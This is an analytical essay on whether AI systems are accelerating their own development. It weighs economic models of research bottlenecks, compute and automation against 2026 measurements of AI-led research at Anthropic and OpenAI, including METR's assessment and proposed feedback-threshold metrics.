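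In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at individual discoveries instead of company budgets. He estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 improvements in the initial training of language models that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Half would still have been possible if each developer had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total computation used to train GPT-2. The imaginary company with 500,000 chips could run 62,500 eight-chip projects at once.

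The compute needed for the discoveries that took substantial resources doubled every year, while the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year by Tadepalli's estimate. After five years at these rates, the experiments would be 32 times as large and the training runs about 1,850 times as large. Important experiments have therefore not had to keep pace with the frontier, contrary to what the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis assumes. But they have still grown, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer of them each year.

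Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, but a few may matter far more than the rest. A study that Tadepalli cites found this kind of imbalance. Its researchers retrained older designs with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only 2.6-fold came from improvements that help equally at every size. The rest came from improvements whose benefit depends on scale, so a team that tried one only on a small model might have seen little benefit and dropped it.

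Researchers can partly avoid this mistake by testing a method at several small sizes and extending the trend. Chan and colleagues note that such extrapolations already work from very small scales and that more research might improve them. But researchers still can't easily tell whether a trend will continue to the largest scale without training a model at that scale.

Forethought thinks compute will hold back AI research less than capital holds back manufacturing. One of its arguments is based on the past decade, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter,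 because the total supply was growing throughout.

Forethought also argues that companies could reorganise. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over long periods than over short ones, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Human firms might take decades, but Forethought suggests fast machine researchers could do it in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because discovering which methods work with little compute would partly depend on experiments.

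Another argument is that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A better researcher might get more from each experiment, whereas an additional researcher of the same quality mainly adds to the queue for compute.

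Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, fixed compute limits research little at first and a lot later. In the table, 100 times the labour gives 6 times the research effort if σ is 0.83 and 10 times if it is 1. With 10,000 times the labour, the figures are 15 and 100. After allowing for compute, Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, but it counts only a gain equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute, achieved in less than a year. A far smaller gain would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition.

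AI companies could narrow this disagreement by publishing figures they already have. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers.

### Tasks that resist automation

A machine workforce could also be short of skills, in which case it may have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks.

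Aghion, Jones and Jones studied this problem for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). In their model, production consists of many complementary tasks, so the least productive ones limit output. Capital, such as machinery, does the automated tasks, and people do the rest. The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones come to dominate it. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

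If machines did nine of a research project's ten equally long tasks 100 times as fast, the one task left to humans would grow from 10% of the project's time to 92%. Automating half of that task would then save far more time than speeding up the machines again.

Aghion and colleagues also found that automating more tasks spreads a fixed stock of capital more thinly, just as it spreads chips more thinly in Tadepalli's model. Automating another task therefore increases output only if machines can do more of it than the people they replace.

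In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share left to people falls towards zero, but the economy grows at a steady exponential rate without exploding. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks that only they can do have become very valuable. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

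This is a warning rather than a proof, since the example takes the pace of automation as given. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would learn the remaining tasks faster, so the weak links would disappear at an increasing rate. In a model summarised in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 13% of tasks is enough for fully explosive growth if the tasks only humans can do can't hold up the rest. If they can, each addition to the machine workforce contributes less than the last, unless machines take over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues note that the underlying research allows for improvements in hardware as well as software, and that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will hold up progress.

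### Two conditions at once

Tadepalli applies weak links to AI research. In his model, some tasks are always left to people, so an explosion requires both the supply of machine labour and the limit set by those tasks to rise fast enough. His central estimates, 1.07 for efficiency returns and 3.45 for capability returns, are above the threshold of 1, but how much confidence they deserve depends on how he reached them.

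The efficiency figure is a ratio of two growth rates. Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency returns would be 1.36 if the highest estimate were correct, but about 0.1, too low for an explosion, if the lowest were. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, so it is probably too pessimistic for companies that already have enormous data centres.

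Tadepalli derives the capability figure in more steps. He starts with METR's measure of the length of task that AI systems can manage, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to hardware. He then uses the times that skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks to infer how much research work consists of longer tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the length AI systems can manage automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

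That estimate depends on the 15 tasks that took longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Real research projects can last months. If Tadepalli had included every task over one hour, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining human work, and capability returns would be about 1.4. He borrowed the elasticity between tasks, 0.61, from a model of the whole economy because nobody has measured it for AI research.

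Both estimates have wide intervals that extend below the threshold. In Tadepalli's random draws, efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of cases and capability returns in 85%, but both did so in only 49%. The last figure reflects the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is better supported, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

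The central estimates don't imply a sudden explosion either. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines how strongly progress accelerates. At a return of 1.07, each doubling of accumulated research raises the pace of progress by about 5%, so doubling the pace would take about 14 such doublings.

The model also leaves out the compute for experiments that Whitfill and Wu studied. Tadepalli does allow for experiments at the top of his range for the growth of research inputs, and using that value alone would reduce the central estimate of efficiency returns to 0.80. The model leaves out a factor that favours an explosion, too. If a machine became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this only as greater efficiency at that task. The model does not cover an explosion driven by better judgement, which is closer to what Good had in mind.

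### Data and training time

Besides diminishing returns, scarce compute and tasks that resist automation, Chan and colleagues consider two further frictions: data and slow processes.

Language models have learned mostly from text on the internet and from demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to demonstrate skills to a machine that is better than they are.

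Developers have partly overcome this problem in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeed. This produces new training data without new human examples, but it works best when checking is quick and reliable. Chan and colleagues think AI research is fairly well suited to the method, because an AI system can change code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow, expensive laboratory experiment.

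AI research is probably a less favourable case than it looks. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new training method will help the next leading model may take a large experiment. When it does, the shortage of data comes from a shortage of compute.

Training takes time as well as chips. A company that spent three months training each generation from scratch could produce at most four a year, however clever its researchers were. Developers can avoid some of this delay by finding methods that need less training, or by improving a model after its main training, for example by teaching it to use tools better.

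Chan and colleagues assume that better software halves the compute needed for a given ability every four and a half months. If that pace continues, a three-month training run would shrink to about three weeks after nine months of progress, but the company would only get the same result sooner. Training a more capable model on the same chips would use some of the gain, so the run would take longer than three weeks.

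There is little evidence on these remedies. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1% (Whitfill and Wu). Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much slow processes would limit an explosion. METR is most uncertain about a different link, which is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

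## Is AI already speeding up its own development in the way the argument needs?

AI is probably speeding up its own development at one leading company, Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But Good's argument requires better machines to keep bringing the next improvement sooner, which is more than a single increase in pace.

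### What the loop would look like in data

Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some index of ability. The company then adopts AI research tools, and the gain rises to 30 points a year and stays there. AI has doubled the pace of its own development, but the better models that follow don't raise the pace any further. In a self-sustaining loop, the yearly gain would keep rising, for example from 15 points to 20, 27 and 36.

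A rising gain could also come from hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in these outside inputs. No company holds these inputs constant, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributed. If the yearly gain rose from 15 to 30 points, and extra chips accounted for 10 of the additional 15, AI could account for at most the remaining 5.

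Many recent figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Cunningham and colleagues treat ability as rising exponentially with this score. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in ability, and an intelligence explosion would appear as a line that bends upwards.

### AI-written code and AI-led research

Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code. Cunningham and colleagues add that the company's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Neither figure measures how quickly the models improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Engineers may also take on jobs they would previously have skipped, because code now takes less effort to produce.

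Gary Marcus concluded in June, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". That was a fair reading of the coding figures, but human control doesn't rule out a feedback loop.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. It grades research work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

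Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The company sorted the tasks into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the index's levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

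Even perfect ratings would not measure speed. The index would show the same 26% whether having Claude lead saved an hour or a week on each task. The other 74% may also include the tasks that delay all the others.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to OpenAI's researchers. It also means that far more chips are being used for this work, so some of any resulting speed-up would come from the extra chips rather than from better models. The share must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again.

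In late November OpenAI also showed how the perplexity of its models after initial training had improved over time, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, as a way to track the pace of development. Outsiders would also need to know how much compute went into each model to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

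### Task lengths and test scores

Anthropic reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is an increase from a little over threefold growth a year to eightfold. Training compute was also growing fast, so the shorter doubling time doesn't show how much AI contributed to the speedup.

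METR is also running out of long tasks. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. If later models have improved even faster, METR can't detect that with its existing tasks.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these tests exaggerate what AI can do because their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work than in the tests. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

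Naam's comparison is better evidence about AI's present ability than about the trend. It covers only four months, and people tend to give a better assistant harder work, which can hide an improvement. But AI research is real work, so the comparison is a good reason not to judge how much AI is speeding up its own development from test results alone.

The Epoch index has risen fairly steadily since 2024 for publicly available models. In September 2026, Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, saw no sign that progress was speeding up. Even thezvi, who expects rapid self-improvement, accepts in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public scores could show one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. A clear upward bend appears only when researchers add models that Anthropic has built but not released.

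### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to those models' scores. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent August to October examining the company's data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

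The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

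The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, and later at 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October, so its development cycle may already be short, although a company can train several models at the same time.

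METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but this doesn't exclude growth in other inputs, such as the chips that run AI researchers or their experiments. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast.

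Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", and he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

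In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity is different from a company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. If the 12-fold figure were accurate and nothing else limited research, Anthropic's models would be improving far more than twice as fast. Either the employees were exaggerating or most of their extra work is not turning into better models.

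METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

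### How strong does the feedback have to be?

A doubled pace can come from feedback that is too weak to sustain itself. In a paper dated 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is and how strong it would need to be. They multiplied three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This compares growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms with growth in research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which gives a return of 1.
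- **The effect of better models on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch index. They called it *x*, because nobody has measured it well.
- **The effect of better algorithms on models.** Epoch AI's data imply that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.

The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

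1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1

So *x* has to be more than about 0.15. Each extra point on the index must add at least 15% to research effort.

To see how close AI had come, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of the period and, based on a survey of Anthropic staff, made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A gain of 15% a point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive.

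Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also depends on experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour counts for a third of total effort, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort by only 59%, or about 3% a point. The feedback would then have to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam's own estimate, also from September, is 5 to 10 times.

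Other assumptions could make the threshold easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress well above and below the threefold rate they used. The table shows the results of their calculation with some of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
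|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold progress, the same 9% would be above the threshold, though 3% would still be below it. The conclusion therefore depends on how fast algorithms are improving, which Tadepalli also found to be the most important thing to measure.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a comparison in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than people half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

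In METR's later interviews and polls, Anthropic employees reported about twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling exceeds the threshold of 15% a point if the newer model scores no more than about five points higher. If labour is only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than two points. These are the same unreliable self-reports, so they can't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But they suggest that a company could be near it even if its average over the past two years is well below it.

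### What Burtsev proposes to measure

Cunningham and colleagues infer the strength of the loop from growth rates and test scores. Burtsev wants researchers to follow an improvement in AI through the research process and into the next system. He writes his reproduction number as

R = χ × a/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI research ability could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ, which he calls operational closure, is the share of that benefit that remains after checking, training and deployment. The third term, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises.

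Suppose a small gain in ability could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit reaches the successor (χ = 0.5) and the remaining problems become 4% harder. *R* is then 0.5 × 6/4, or 0.75, and the effect of the gain fades. If the company got better at checking and using its machines' work, so that χ rose to 0.8, *R* would be 1.2 with the same model. Removing the bottleneck in human code review at Anthropic could therefore matter as much as building a more capable Claude.

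Feedback can also have large effects when *R* stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *R* never reaches 1, but feedback still cuts the time needed to reach a high level of ability from 96 years to 74. He chose the numbers for illustration, because existing data can't be used to estimate *a*, χ and σ separately. Since feedback can speed up development even when *R* is below 1, a faster pace at Anthropic isn't enough to show whether the process amplifies itself. Researchers would have to find out whether each gain in AI research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

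Studying one company might also miss the threshold. Suppose each of two companies passes on 0.7 of any gain to its own next system and 0.4 to its rival's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain the loop alone. But if both make a gain of 1, each then receives 0.7 from itself and 0.4 from its rival, a total of 1.1, so the gains grow. Burtsev concludes that AI development as a whole could amplify itself even if no single company did.

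*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people. That share would rise if machines replaced researchers, but also if a company bought more chips. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out the more basic difficulty that the public depends almost entirely on the information companies choose to release. It warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

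### How near is the threshold?

Some people inside AI companies think this kind of self-acceleration is close enough to act on. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown in AI development. His colleague Jack Clark had said in May that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

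After METR's assessment, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This is a weak basis for a date because it extends a single change of pace, which METR thought might be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and assumes that the next changes will follow on schedule. But cautious forecasters have also done badly. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

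Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises a different argument, made by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Within a few years, AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, because persistent systems can find many improvements that people have overlooked. The comparison works best for tasks that are quick to check, such as making a program run faster, and less well for new training methods.

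Anthropic's tests of its models fit this distinction. Cunningham and colleagues report that the models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even people given 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complicated debugging. A loop that ran only on optimisation problems could produce a spurt of progress and then stall.

Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, but he doesn't expect a sudden explosion. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that an explosion is unlikely. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to come by. METR's findings weaken Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration. They are much weaker evidence against his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because feedback well below that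 threshold could still have doubled Anthropic's pace.

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, which appeared at the end of November 2025, made stronger claims, some of which are out of date given data from 2026. It found no inflection point in AI progress and attributed improvements to money and hardware under human control. METR has since found that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled from about October 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The paper also listed the current impact of recursive self-improvement as "None observed", which is no longer true if the term covers AI that helps people build better AI.

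The chart of steady progress in Mohamed El Louadi's paper is not good evidence on this question. El Louadi calculated its "observed" line from the growth in training compute and a rule that predicts performance from compute, not from measurements of how well models performed. The line therefore can't show an acceleration caused by better algorithms, even if one has happened.

His central claim was that no AI system had ever improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without people. That claim still holds, as nothing published in 2026 shows a system doing so. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area of research that Anthropic measured in August, and the company's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through AI working alone. METR did see some signs, though, that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.
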